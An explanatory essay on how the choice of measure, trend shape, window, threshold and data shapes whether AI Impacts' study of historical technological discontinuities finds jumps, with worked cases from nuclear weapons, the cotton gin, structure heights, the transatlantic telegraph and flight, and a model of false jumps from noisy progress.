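# How the choice of measure affects the finding of technological jumps

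## What is a technological jump, and what choices go into finding one?

A technological jump, or discontinuity, is progress that arrives far earlier than the past trend implied. This performance trend is a series of dated values of one measure, such as the longest bridge span in the world or the rating of the best chess program at the end of each year. For example, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) describe the 50% model horizon, which is the difficulty of the tasks that an AI model completes half of the time, and cite a finding that it has doubled about every seven months. A model released next month would be a jump on that measure if the trend implied that its horizon was still a decade away.

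Most technologies can be measured in many ways, and whether a researcher finds a jump can depend on which measure they plot. The atomic bomb is a common example. AI Impacts, a research group interested in how AI may develop, studied it in *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. The group found that the bomb was about seven thousand years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per kilogram but showed no clear gain in energy per dollar. Anyone who counts jumps in the history of technology therefore has to decide what to measure, and then make many other choices.

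### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) measures a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same improvement. The group's later *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* also subtracts the years that have passed since the earlier measurement. In its example, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year. A new development takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but 5 of those years have already passed, so the development came 95 years early.

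Jump in years = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly gain − years elapsed

= (800 − 600) ÷ 2 − 5 = 95

The subtraction matters when progress has stalled. If a measure stays flat for a century and then gains the century's expected progress in one step, the formula gives zero, however sudden the step seemed at the time. AI Impacts excludes cases where something is counted for the first time. For example, the first scooter of a new brand raises the number of such scooters from zero to one, which amounts to infinitely many years of progress at the previous rate of zero.

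Many technologies improve by a steady percentage each year rather than by a steady amount. For these exponential trends the same formula works on logarithms:

Jump in years = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ past yearly growth of the logarithm − years elapsed

Suppose the measure in the example had stood at 500 units fifty years before it reached 600. A straight line through those two points rises 2 units a year, which gives a jump of 95 years. An exponential through them grows about 0.36 percent a year, so the step from 600 to 800 equals about 79 years of growth, and the jump is 74 years. For a rising series, an exponential through the same points always gives a smaller jump than a straight line, because steady percentage growth already implies larger and larger yearly gains.

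The two readings can give very different sizes for the same jump. Engineers rate an explosive by the weight of TNT that would do the same work. On that scale, the study's data begin at 0.5 in the year 800, reach 1.85 in 1942 and jump to 4,500 with the "Fat Man" bomb of 1945. On an exponential trend, that jump equals about 6,800 years of progress, hence the rounded figure of seven thousand. On a straight line through the same two early points, it equals about 3.8 million years. AI Impacts mentions only that a linear trend, or an exponential one without the early gunpowder figure, still gives more than three thousand years. Each of these numbers exceeds any threshold a researcher might set, but a jump of 12 years on one reading could fall below the threshold on the other and go uncounted.

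### The AI Impacts study

The formula comes from AI Impacts' main project, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). Katja Grace, Rick Korzekwa, Asya Bergal and Daniel Kokotajlo, its primary authors, last revised it substantially in April 2020. They wanted to know how often past technologies jumped, as a baseline for forecasting AI. Researchers disagree about whether AI will jump on its way to human-level ability, and the answer affects how much warning people would get and how far power might shift. If past technologies rarely jumped, a forecaster needs strong, specific reasons to expect AI to do so.

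Contributors collected around ninety suggestions by asking the public on Facebook and Quora, taking tips in conversation, and searching Google Images for abrupt graphs. They also found some while investigating others. AI Impacts (2015) offered bounties of roughly $50 to $500 for a good example, paying more for larger and sharper changes and for measures that covered a broad category of things. Each entry had to take the form "A caused abrupt progress in metric B", so it named both a breakthrough and a measure. At the end of 2019, around fifty suggestions had not been fully investigated.

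For each case they investigated, the researchers looked for historical data on measures that the breakthrough might have affected, and the data they could find largely determined which trends they studied. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They called a discontinuity substantial if it was a jump of at least 10 years, large if it was a jump of at least 100 years, and robust if a researcher judged that it departed clearly from a well-formed trend.

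| | All substantial | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuities | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Events that produced them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |

The bottom row differs from the top one because a single event can jump on several measures. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14 large robust discontinuities, on three measures of structure height. The *Great Eastern*, a Victorian steamship, accounts for two (tonnage and displacement), as does the first non-stop transatlantic flight (speed for passengers and for military payloads). Seven more events account for one each: the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile and a superconductor of 1987. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in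 history*, treats the ten events as the more interesting number because anyone can define arbitrarily many similar trends, which raises the count of jumps without finding a new breakthrough.

The team picked trends that looked likely to contain a discontinuity, so 20 out of 38 does not mean that about half of all technologies jump. It offers its figures as a loose upper bound on how common discontinuities are in similar trends. But the count could be slightly low, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps outside that period. Grace also expects errors in the details. She would not be surprised if the list of ten changed by an entry or two, but she would be if it gained or lost more than three.

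### From a breakthrough to a verdict

Classifying a breakthrough as a jump involves at least eight choices. The study's methodology page is unusually open about them, so readers can see which were made by applying a rule and which relied on a person's judgment.

1. The area comes first: ships, say, or cotton. AI Impacts followed no formal procedure here. Its researchers favoured areas that seemed likely to contain a jump and that came with usable data. This was judgement throughout.

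2. Next comes the measure. A new cotton gin might change the weight of cotton ginned per worker per day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of injuries among the workers; AI Impacts names eight such measures and remarks that even these still need further specification. The researchers left out measures that seemed contrived or far from anyone's concern, along with near copies of a measure that they already knew to jump. Again they relied on judgement.

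3. A series can follow the record or the typical value. Here the study had a rule: enter the best value that the researchers are confident of at each date. If a figure for 1909 lies somewhere between 10 and 12, they enter 10, and if an advance came at an unknown time between 2010 and 2015, they date it to 2015. A record follows the single leading ship or gun, and the average ship or gun may well have improved more smoothly. Totals such as books printed or deaths from syphilis have no record-holder, so there the rule has less to do.

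4. The data have to come from somewhere. The team used some ready-made datasets and otherwise searched online until its members felt that they had most of what was readily available, with particular care for the years just before a suspected jump. They excluded points with fewer than two predecessors, and points where they suspected that earlier data were missing. Such gaps can create jumps. Two cotton gins of 1747 and 1788 register as discontinuities of over a thousand years each, and AI Impacts warns that its own ignorance of earlier machines could easily explain both.

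5. Then the researcher decides on a linear or a logarithmic scale, that is, on the shape of the trend. The study had defaults: a straight line if the series does not curve upward, an exponential in ambiguous cases, and no general search for a better-fitting curve. A person still had to look at the graph and say which case applied. The defaults have consequences, too. Royal Navy warships grew along something close to a hyperbola, and AI Impacts reports that a hyperbolic trend removes every substantial jump from their record.

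6. The window fixes how far back "the past trend" reaches. Researchers chose it by eye, with a habit to guide them: after one jump they kept the old trend, and after two in a row they started a new, faster one. Inside the window a rule took over, and the past rate was simply the average between the first and last points, with no line of best fit. Land speed records contain no substantial jump against one straight line through the whole series and four against several shorter lines. AI forecasters face the same choice. METR (January 2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, put the doubling time of its task horizons at about 196 days over the series since 2019 and at 89 days since 2024, in *Time Horizon 1.1*. A new model has to be far better to stand out against the second trend than against the first.

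7. The threshold separates a jump from ordinary unevenness. The study fixed two, at 10 and 100 years. A chess program that in 2007 stood a bit more than five years ahead of its trend falls below both. The bounty notice had drawn a different line, and called more than twenty times the normal annual progress ideal.

8. Last comes robustness. A noisy, short or sparse series leaves so much doubt about its own continuation that a point far above the best guess is no great surprise. A researcher therefore went through the discontinuities and marked those that clearly broke with an established trend. Grace describes these verdicts as her own judgement, and the team published them in a spreadsheet.

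The fixed rules mostly concern the arithmetic. Choosing the areas, measures and trends beforehand took judgement, and so did deciding afterwards which discontinuities were robust. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities, 68 failed the robustness test, including 25 of the 39 large ones. The test guards against some of the weakest findings the formula can produce, those in which a few scattered old data points are treated as a trend. But two careful people could judge the same graph differently, and the headline figure of ten events depends on one person's judgement.

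A complete set of such choices is a specification. Even with the area settled, two defensible options at each of the other seven steps would give 128 specifications for the same breakthrough. Many would lead to the same finding, but a single published result cannot show how many would not.

### Three ideas from statistics

Psychologists have met this problem in their own work. They use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the defensible choices an analyst makes about data, measures and methods, any of which can change the result. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 of them, from the first hypothesis to the final report. One is to measure the same thing in several ways and choose among the measures later. A psychologist studying anxiety, for example, can give out several questionnaires,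 record heart rate and measure the skin's electrical response, then report whichever shows an effect.

Researchers can make these choices in good faith, since many are arbitrary but unavoidable. The problem arises when they let the results guide their choices. Psychologists usually accept a 5 percent risk of a false positive, which is a finding of an effect where none exists. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) shows that flexibility in collecting, analysing and reporting data raises the actual risk far above 5 percent.

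Wicherts and colleagues drew up their list for significance testing, though they consider most of its items relevant to other statistical approaches. AI Impacts ran no significance tests and stated no error rate for its thresholds of 10 and 100 years. In a search for jumps, the nearest thing to a false positive is a discontinuity that would disappear under an equally sensible choice of measure, data or trend line.

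The narrower problem of multiple comparisons is that the more tests a researcher runs, the higher the chance that at least one gives a false finding. Fallacy Files' *The Multiple Comparisons Fallacy* compares this to a marksman who paints a bullseye on a barn, fires at the barn twenty times at random, hits the bullseye once and hides the nineteen misses. It also describes a Swedish epidemiological study that other scientists accused of this error after seeing how many things had been measured.

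The Texas sharpshooter fires at the side of a barn and only afterwards draws a circle round a cluster of the bullet holes (*The Texas Sharpshooter Fallacy*, 2010). Bayesian Spectacles' *Origin of the Texas Sharpshooter* uses him as a symbol of finding one's hypothesis in the data. AI Impacts gives a deliberately silly technological example of a measure that jumps because its inventor built it around the jump: the average weekly rate of seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one particular grocery store, over the period in which her household discovered that this store had the cheapest seltzer.

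In a search through history for technological jumps, selective reporting and post hoc metrics need different remedies. Suppose an engineer chooses twenty measures of a new engine before its first run, then reports only the one that showed a jump. Publishing the other nineteen results would let readers discount that jump. Now suppose the engineer watches the engine run and then chooses a single measure on which it excels. This is a post hoc metric, meaning one defined or selected after the breakthrough was known. The engineer has no list of misses to publish, because nobody knows how many other measures the engineer would have been willing to choose.

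## Why does the same breakthrough jump on one measure and not on another?

The size of a jump is the gain from a breakthrough divided by the past yearly rate of progress. Switching measures can change the gain, the past rate or both. The table lists eight breakthroughs from AI Impacts' study that look much more abrupt on one measure than on another. "Under 10" means the researchers found no substantial jump.

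| Breakthrough | Measure with the larger jump | Years | Another measure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomb, 1945 | Energy per kilogram | about 7,000 | Energy per dollar | no clear progress |
| Eiffel Tower, 1889 | Tallest structure ever | about 10,000 | Tallest freestanding structure then standing | 54 |
| Washington Monument, 1884 | Tallest structure ever | 106 | Tallest freestanding structure then standing | under 10 |
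| Burj Khalifa, 2009 | Tallest building ever | 90 | Tallest freestanding structure ever | 32 |
| Whitney's cotton gin, 1793 | Cotton ginned per person per day | 10 to 25 | Cost per value of cotton ginned | probably not large |
| Transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 | Data rate times distance | under 10 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Passenger speed across the Atlantic | 351 | Airspeed record | under 10 |
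| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Payload speed across the Atlantic | about 500 | Passenger speed across the Atlantic | none, as it carried nobody |

### Nuclear weapons: energy per kilogram and energy per dollar

Energy per kilogram combines only two of an explosive's many attributes. It leaves out others, such as bulk, price and the number of aircraft needed for delivery. The "Fat Man" bomb released about 2,400 times as much energy per kilogram as the best explosive of 1942, but each kilogram also cost vastly more, so the energy per dollar was roughly the same.

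In *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015), Grace attributed the jump in energy per kilogram to a natural gap between chemical and nuclear fuels. TNT stores 4.6 megajoules per kilogram, and uranium stores about 81 million. Compressed hydrogen, the most energy-dense chemical fuel in her table, stores 142, while tritium, the least energy-dense nuclear fuel, stores about 584,000. Nothing in the table lies between the two groups, so engineers could not have crossed the gap by finding slightly better materials each year. Grace also argued that they could not have started with a weak nuclear bomb, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass.

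A commenter on Grace's post objected that nuclear weapons can be very weak, citing the American Davy Crockett, which had the energy of about 10 tons of TNT. Someone else replied that Grace meant energy per kilogram, and by that measure even the Davy Crockett seems to resemble other nuclear weapons. If both were right, a series of small early bombs could have made the record for energy per bomb rise more gradually, while the record for energy per kilogram still jumped.

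There is no such natural gap between the prices of nuclear and conventional explosives. In 2014 dollars, AI Impacts put TNT at about $10,400 a ton, and the same energy from ammonium nitrate at about $5,600. An additional Fat Man bomb cost about $335 million and released the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT, which comes to $16,800 a ton. Dividing the $20 billion cost of the whole Manhattan Project among the nine bombs that existed by the end of the 1946 tests gives $111,000 a ton. Energy from early nuclear bombs therefore cost 1.6 times as much as the same energy from TNT if development is excluded, and 11 times as much if it is included.

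The evidence for these prices is weak. The cost of the bomb, about $25 million in the money of the time, comes from an anecdote in which the pilot guessed the figure when an admiral asked him just before take-off. The conventional prices, which AI Impacts dates to 1920, come from congressional hearings on a spending bill for 1918. AI Impacts also had no long series of earlier prices, so it could not calculate a jump in energy per dollar and found only that there was no clear sign of progress.

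Both comparisons set a complete nuclear bomb against only the explosive filling of a conventional one. This hardly affects the result for weight, because adding the casings of the conventional bombs would only make the 2,400-fold gain somewhat larger. But it could reverse the result for cost. If a casing, fuse and assembly added 60 percent to the price of the TNT, the two kinds of bomb would cost the same per unit of energy, excluding development costs. The data make a thousandfold gain in energy per dollar very unlikely, but they are too rough to show whether there was a small gain or a loss.

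Explosive energy from nuclear weapons became cheaper later. AI Impacts gives a very approximate cost of $400 per ton of TNT equivalent for a set of American weapons planned in 2013, which is a small fraction of the price of TNT. Energy per dollar may therefore have improved greatly over seven decades without jumping in 1945.

Even "cost-effectiveness" covers several measures. *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (Grace, 2015) points out that a single plane could deliver a nuclear weapon, while delivering the same energy in small bombs took many planes and crews, which cost far more than the bombs. Someone who included delivery costs might find the jump again. Grace also suggested destruction per dollar and the effect on the chance of winning the war, which are closer to what a government wants but much harder to measure.

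### What Whitney's cotton gin improved

The first transatlantic cable and the first nuclear bomb each excelled at something easy to state, but Eli Whitney's cotton gin, a machine for pulling cotton fibre off its seeds, was better than its rivals in some respects and worse in others. AI Impacts lists eight measures for a new gin: output per worker, cost, injuries, speed in an ideal laboratory test, the total amount that users clean in a day, output per worker adjusted for the quality of both the cotton and the worker, the number of gins in use, and the value of cotton.

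AI Impacts' *Effect of Eli Whitney's cotton gin on historic trends in cotton ginning* examines two of the eight measures. In pounds ginned per person per day, an improved version of Whitney's machine was 23 years ahead of the trend. The researchers had no reliable figure for the original 1793 machine, but they reasoned that it was at most 25 years ahead, and 13 years ahead if it accounted for half of the improved version's gain over the previous machine. They estimated that the original was 10 to 25 years ahead.

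They had no data series for the cost of ginning a given value of cotton, so they argued from other evidence. Whitney's gin damaged the fibre, which textile makers disliked, but it could process short-staple cotton, which was easy to grow and hard to clean. The older foot gin needed skilled workers and could injure them. The mill gin that Joseph Eve introduced in 1788 saved labour, but it was expensive and needed wind, water or animals to drive it. Pounds ginned per person per day leaves out these differences, which do not all favour the same machine.

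Planters' response was also mixed. Most plantations had one of the new gins within five years, but the foot gin remained in use for at least sixty years. American cotton production was already growing fast before 1793 and continued on much the same path. AI Impacts tentatively doubted that the new gin was a large jump in cost per value, but thought it might have been a moderate one.

Popular accounts tend to use a different comparison. According to DPLA's *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery*, an enslaved person needed about ten hours to clean one pound of cotton by hand, while two people with Whitney's gin could clean about fifty pounds in the same time. That is a 25-fold gain per person over cleaning by hand. DocsTeach, an American teaching site, points out that gins had existed for centuries, though it calls Whitney's the first to clean short-staple cotton. The historian Angela Lakwete,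 whom AI Impacts quotes at length, writes that most planters were already using foot gins for that variety. If she is right, Whitney's gin was competing with the foot gin, and the 25-fold figure leaves out that comparison.

### The Eiffel Tower against two sets of predecessors

The role of predecessors is easier to see in the heights of structures, because the data are better and the heights are undisputed. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* tracks four records: the tallest structure ever built on land, the tallest freestanding structure ever built (one without supporting cables), the tallest freestanding structure still standing at each date, and the tallest building ever built.

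The Eiffel Tower reached 300 metres in 1889. On the first three records, it replaced the Washington Monument, which had reached 169.3 metres in 1884. The gain is 130.7 metres on all three, so the difference between 54 and 10,000 years comes entirely from their different past rates of progress.

Old spires burned or fell down, so the record for structures still standing sometimes dropped. Later cathedrals could then break it without matching the tallest spires of the past. St Nikolai in Hamburg took the standing record in 1874 with 147.3 metres. From there to the Washington Monument, the record rose by 22 metres in ten years, or 2.2 metres a year, and this rate reproduces the published figure:

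(300 − 169.3) ÷ 2.2 − 5 ≈ 54 years

St Nikolai never held the record for the tallest structure ever, because Lincoln Cathedral had been taller in the Middle Ages. That record had barely risen since the pyramids. A jump equal to 10,000 years of progress at the earlier rate implies that the record had been rising by only about a centimetre a year.

Which other structures jump also depends on which of the two records is used. The Washington Monument was a 106-year jump in the record for tallest structure ever built, but was unexceptional among structures still standing. Three cathedrals, Beauvais (1569), St Nikolai and Rouen (1876), were jumps of 138, 224 and 307 years in the standing record, although none was the tallest structure ever built.

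Both records are reasonable measures. The tallest structure ever built is a better guide to what builders knew how to do, since a fire in a spire does not destroy that knowledge. But its average rate of growth includes thousands of years in which hardly anyone tried to beat the pyramids, and someone who had watched the cathedrals of the 1870s go up would have expected faster progress than that average. The Eiffel Tower counts as a substantial jump on either measure. AI Impacts left it off the list of ten large robust events, so the researchers were not convinced that the tower broke with a clear trend, even given the 10,000-year figure.

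The fourth record excludes the Eiffel Tower. The usual rule, given in the Skyscraper Center's *Eiffel Tower*, is that usable floors must occupy at least half of a building's height, and the tower has only three floors. New York's Singer Building, at 187 metres, therefore counts as a jump of 383 years in 1908, although people had been able to climb well above that height in the Eiffel Tower since 1889. The Burj Khalifa, at 830 metres, was a jump of 90 years among buildings and 32 years among freestanding structures, but not a substantial jump among all structures. Radio and television masts had held that record since 1954, including one of 629 metres in North Dakota.

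### The telegraph and the length of the message

The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic began carrying messages in August 1858. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, a length the researchers chose "somewhat arbitrarily". The length matters because the cable carried a single signal quickly but was slow to carry many, so each extra word added to the sending time, whereas a ship takes the same time to deliver one page or a hundred.

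According to Grace, the cable needed 16 hours for a message of 98 words, which was Queen Victoria's greeting to President Buchanan. That is about 6.1 words an hour. Grace also estimated that a ship would be just as fast for a message of about 1,400 words. At the Queen's rate, the cable would need 229 hours for those, or nine and a half days, which fits her figure of about nine days for a crossing at the record steamship speed. If the cable's rate was constant, its advantage over a ship is:

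Advantage = ship's time ÷ cable's time = 1,400 ÷ number of words

A message of 140 characters has about 25 words. The cable would deliver it in 4.1 hours, 56 times as fast as the ship.

The rate varied between messages. Buchanan's reply had 149 words, according to Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018), and took ten hours, according to CFR Education (2017). That is about 15 words an hour, more than twice the rate for the Queen's message.

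| Length of message | Cable's time at the Queen's rate | Advantage over a ship | Advantage at Buchanan's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 words | 4.1 hours | 56 times | 136 times |
| 98 words | 16 hours | 14 times | 35 times |
| 1,400 words | 229 hours | none | 2.4 times |

At Buchanan's rate, the telegraph would have beaten the ship for messages of up to about 3,400 words. Conversable Economist gives a much slower rate, reporting that the first official message, 14 words beginning "Glory to God in the highest", took about 17 hours. At that rate, a ship would have been faster for any message over about 190 words. However, 17 hours is suspiciously close to the time for the Queen's message, and somebody may have confused the two.

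AI Impacts' arbitrary choice of 140 characters affects the size of the jump in years much more than whether the jump counts as large. Assuming, as a rough estimate, that its 2,085 years correspond to the 56-fold advantage, the jump for a message as long as the Queen's would shrink to about 500 years on a straight-line trend or 1,400 years on an exponential one. It would fall below a hundred years at around 400 words on the straight-line trend and 1,150 on the exponential one. The cable therefore remains a large jump for any message that people would normally have sent by telegram.

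The result is different when the measure is total capacity. In nine and a half days of continuous work, the cable could carry 1,400 words at the rate of the Queen's message, while a steamship could carry sacks of letters. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) multiplies the rate at which a technology carries data by the distance it carries them, and finds no jump of more than ten years on this measure between 1840 and 2015. AI Impacts later added a note to the page about uncorrected errors, which it thinks are unlikely to affect that conclusion.

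A measure that accounts for reliability could put the jump in a different year. The transatlantic cable failed in September 1858 after its insulation deteriorated, and messages went by ship again until a permanent cable opened in 1866. AI Impacts recorded the fastest system that had ever worked, so it found one jump in 1858 and another, of 1,335 years, in 1866. A series of the fastest service available at the end of each year would show no jump in 1858.

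### Progress that waits behind a threshold

Samuel Morse sent a message by telegraph from Washington to Baltimore in 1844. The telegraph was already faster than any ship, but no cable crossed the Atlantic for another fourteen years, so until then it had no effect on the record for transatlantic message speed. AI Impacts expected this narrow measure to jump more easily than message speed in general, because it leaves out every technology that works only on land or over short distances.

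In June 1919, John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at an average of 106 knots, about four times as fast as the quickest ocean liner. AI Impacts found that this put the speed of passenger travel across the Atlantic 351 years ahead of its trend. Yet the general airspeed record, which begins in 1903, shows no substantial jump until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, put it 19 years ahead. Aircraft had been getting faster fairly steadily, but they couldn't compete with ships across the Atlantic until 1919.

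Aircraft needed range to cross the Atlantic faster than a liner. The ocean has few places for a technical stop, according to *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* from The Geography of Transport Systems, and a non-stop flight meant covering about 1,600 miles. A few weeks before Alcock and Brown's non-stop flight, another crew crossed in several legs and took more than ten days, longer than a good liner took.

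Grace illustrates the effect with the Wright brothers' first aeroplane. In 1903 it flew at up to 30 miles an hour, about the average speed of the fastest liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been six years ahead of the ships, too little to count as a substantial jump. By 1919, aircraft were 351 years ahead. Each year that aircraft lacked the range to cross therefore added, on average, about 22 years to the eventual jump. Grace cautions that she is comparing the aeroplane's top speed with the liner's average, and that on equal terms the aeroplane would probably not have been ahead at all, which would make the hidden progress between 1903 and 1919 even larger.

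A slow version is even less feasible for an intercontinental ballistic missile, which burns its fuel early and then coasts, so it must be fast to reach its target. The first was the Soviet R-7 of 1957, which travelled at around 10,000 knots. Until then, the fastest way to send a weapon across the Atlantic was by ship or plane, so the records for weapons and passengers were the same. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* puts the R-7 about 500 years ahead of the previous trend.

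Because a ballistic missile coasts, its range depends on its speed. It needs about 7,000 knots to cross even the narrowest part of the Atlantic. AI Impacts calculated that the jump would have been less than a hundred years of progress only if the missile's horizontal speed had been below 2,314 knots. At that speed, it would have come down within 300 kilometres.

A threshold does not always produce a jump. Grace notes that if aircraft had improved as quickly as rockets, planes would already have been faster when the first missile crossed the ocean. She also argues that someone who followed the speed of rockets could have predicted the jump of 1957, since rockets were gaining on planes and physics determined the speed they needed for the crossing. In such a case, the measure that shows an abrupt jump is a poor basis for forecasting, and the new technology's progress before it reaches the threshold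 is much more useful.

### Which kinds of measure jump most?

These mechanisms suggest that some measures should jump more often than others. AI Impacts sorted its 38 trends in two ways. The first separates technical measures (basic physical quantities such as the temperature of a superconductor) from measures of products, industries and society. The second ranks measures by how closely they match what people want. A *feature*, such as the size of a ship, is a good quality that falls well short of the main purpose. A *performance proxy*, such as cotton ginned per person per day, roughly captures the purpose. A *value proxy*, such as the price of books, also accounts for cost.

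| Type of measure | Trends | Substantial jumps | Jumps per trend | Trends with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 13 |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 4 |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| All rarer types | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 1 |

Product features have about four and a half times as many jumps per trend as technical features, and about fourteen times as many as product performance proxies. Grace guessed in 2015 that progress would be smoother on measures people care about, because people search hard for improvements there and find many small ones. Atlantic crossing records offer some support for this. Between 1841 and 1909, when liners competed for the Blue Riband, an unofficial speed prize, passenger speed had one substantial jump, of ten years. Larger jumps followed in the age of aircraft, when fewer people seem to have been trying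 for the record. In 1979, an airliner built in 1965 set the record for a crossing below the speed of sound, so someone could probably have set it earlier.

Designers can also improve one feature greatly by sacrificing others. The Paris Gun, with which Germany shelled Paris in the First World War, fired its shells 25 miles up and was 227 years ahead of the trend in altitude. But the shells were small, the barrel wore out quickly and the gun was too inaccurate to hit any target smaller than a city. A measure of military usefulness would have reflected these weaknesses. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building.

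The pattern is suggestive, but many of the jumps behind it are not independent. Of the 73 jumps in product features, 58 come from three areas: structure heights (25), ship sizes (17) and Atlantic speeds (16). Many of these are the same event counted on similar measures. Without the four series of structure heights, the average for product features falls from 4.6 to 4.0, which is still far above the averages for the other types.

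Assigning measures to classes also takes judgement, and the result is more sensitive to this choice. The totals fit only if AI Impacts treated the three Atlantic speeds as product features. But speed is arguably what a telegram or an express liner is for, which would make those measures performance proxies. Moving the three trends, with their 16 jumps, would lower the average for product features only slightly, to 4.4, but raise the average for performance proxies from 0.3 to 2.0. This would reduce the difference from fourteenfold to about twofold.

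The samples are also small. Thirteen of 16 product features had a jump, compared with two of six performance proxies. If the type of measure made no difference and the trends were independent, distributing the 15 jumps at random among the 22 trends would give the proxies two or fewer about 5 percent of the time. The trends overlap, so the evidence is weaker than that figure implies.

An average per trend also doesn't account for how long each trend lasts or how many data points it contains. The researchers traced structure heights back to before the pyramids, but deaths from syphilis only to 1916. For seven trends, they had so little data that they could mostly check only whether one particular point was a jump, and they found no jumps in those trends. Grace adds that features may be easier to measure, so researchers both choose them more often and find more jumps in them. People may also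 be better at spotting jumps in some types of trend, and so have suggested more trends of those types with jumps to the study.

The value proxies would test Grace's guess most directly, since they come closest to what people want. The study has only three, and none contains a jump. But Grace notes that they were particularly hard to measure and that the researchers were more likely to have missed jumps there.

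## How much does trying many measures raise the chance of finding a jump?

A researcher who plots eight measures of a cotton gin has eight chances to find a jump. Even if the gin was an ordinary improvement on every measure, a few unusually good years or a gap in the records could make one series cross the threshold for a jump. How often this happens depends on the number of measures, how closely they move together and how uneven progress normally is.

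### The chance of at least one false jump

Suppose that each measure has a probability p of showing a false jump, and so a probability 1 − p of showing none. If the measures are independent, the probability that all k of them show none is (1 − p)^k. The rest is the probability of at least one false jump:

Chance of at least one false jump = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At the 5 percent significance threshold that psychologists usually use, eight tests give at least one false finding 34 percent of the time, and twenty tests do so 64 percent of the time. When the number of tests multiplied by the chance of a false finding in each is small, the chance of at least one false finding is close to that product, so eight measures carry nearly eight times the risk of one.

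Psychologists set p directly by choosing a significance level, but someone looking for jumps chooses a threshold in years, so p depends on how irregular progress is. Calculating p requires a model of progress without breakthroughs.

### Ten-year jumps from ordinary noise

In a simple model, a technology's performance rises by an average of 0.05 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 5 percent. Each year's change also includes random noise, which is normally distributed and independent of the noise in other years. Every year's change comes from the same distribution, so a jump is just an unusually large draw. The progress in that year may be real, but it isn't evidence of a breakthrough that needs its own explanation.

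A 10-year discontinuity requires 11 years of progress in a single year, because the formula subtracts the year that passed. That is a step of 11 × 0.05 = 0.55, or a gain of 73 percent. Average progress accounts for 0.05 of this, so noise has to account for the other 0.50.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Noise needed, in standard deviations | Chance of a false jump on one measure in a century | Chance on at least one of eight independent measures |
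|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.003% | 0.02% |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 4% | 29% |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 46% | 99% |

With noise of 0.15, searching eight measures instead of one raises the chance of a false jump from 4 to 29 percent. Raising the noise by a third, to 0.20, has a larger effect, increasing the chance for a single measure from 4 to 46 percent. A threshold in years doesn't adjust for noise, so a ten-year threshold is easier to meet for a technology that improves in fits and starts than for one that improves steadily.

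Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, fitted a similar model to the costs of 53 real technologies, from transistors to Japanese beer. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift: it moves by an average amount each year plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested the model by making more than 6,000 forecasts from past dates, using only earlier data, and comparing them with the recorded costs. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the model predicted, provided it assumed that shocks in neighbouring years tended to go in the same direction.

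Farmer and Lafond also found that technologies that improve faster are noisier. In their fitted line, the standard deviation of the noise is 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. For a technology improving at 5 percent a year, that is about 0.06, which is far below the values in the example, and at that level false ten-year jumps would practically never occur.

Individual technologies can be far from typical, though. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the costs of American milk and of primary aluminium both fell by about 2 percent a year, but the standard deviation of the noise was about 0.02 for milk and 0.08 for aluminium. At that rate of improvement, a ten-year jump needs a random change of 0.20, which is ten standard deviations for milk and about two and a half for aluminium. Under the model, the chance of a false jump over a century would be essentially zero for milk and a little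 under half for aluminium.

Slow progress generally makes false jumps more likely, because ten years of it amounts to very little. On the fitted line, the chance of a false jump in a century is about 1.5 percent for a technology that improves by 1 percent a year and 83 percent for one that improves by half a percent. These figures extrapolate the line, since Farmer and Lafond left out technologies whose improvement was too slow to distinguish from zero. But some historical records, such as the heights of structures, barely changed for centuries.

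### When the past rate is itself uncertain

The example assumes that the researcher knows the true average rate of progress. In practice, researchers have to estimate it. Farmer and Lafond and AI Impacts both do so from the first and last data points. With noise of 0.15, the estimate from a century of data has a standard error of 0.015, so a true rate of 0.05 could easily look like 0.035. A ten-year jump would then need a step of 0.385 instead of 0.55.

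Estimates that are too high make false jumps rarer, but not by enough to offset the estimates that are too low. Averaged over the possible errors, the chance of a false jump in the next year is about 1.2 percent, compared with 0.04 percent when the rate is known. So even with a century of data, the risk is about thirty times as high as in the simple example, and it is higher still with a shorter series.

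AI Impacts mostly uses records, which reduces the risk somewhat, because performance that only returns to its earlier level after a bad year doesn't look like a jump.

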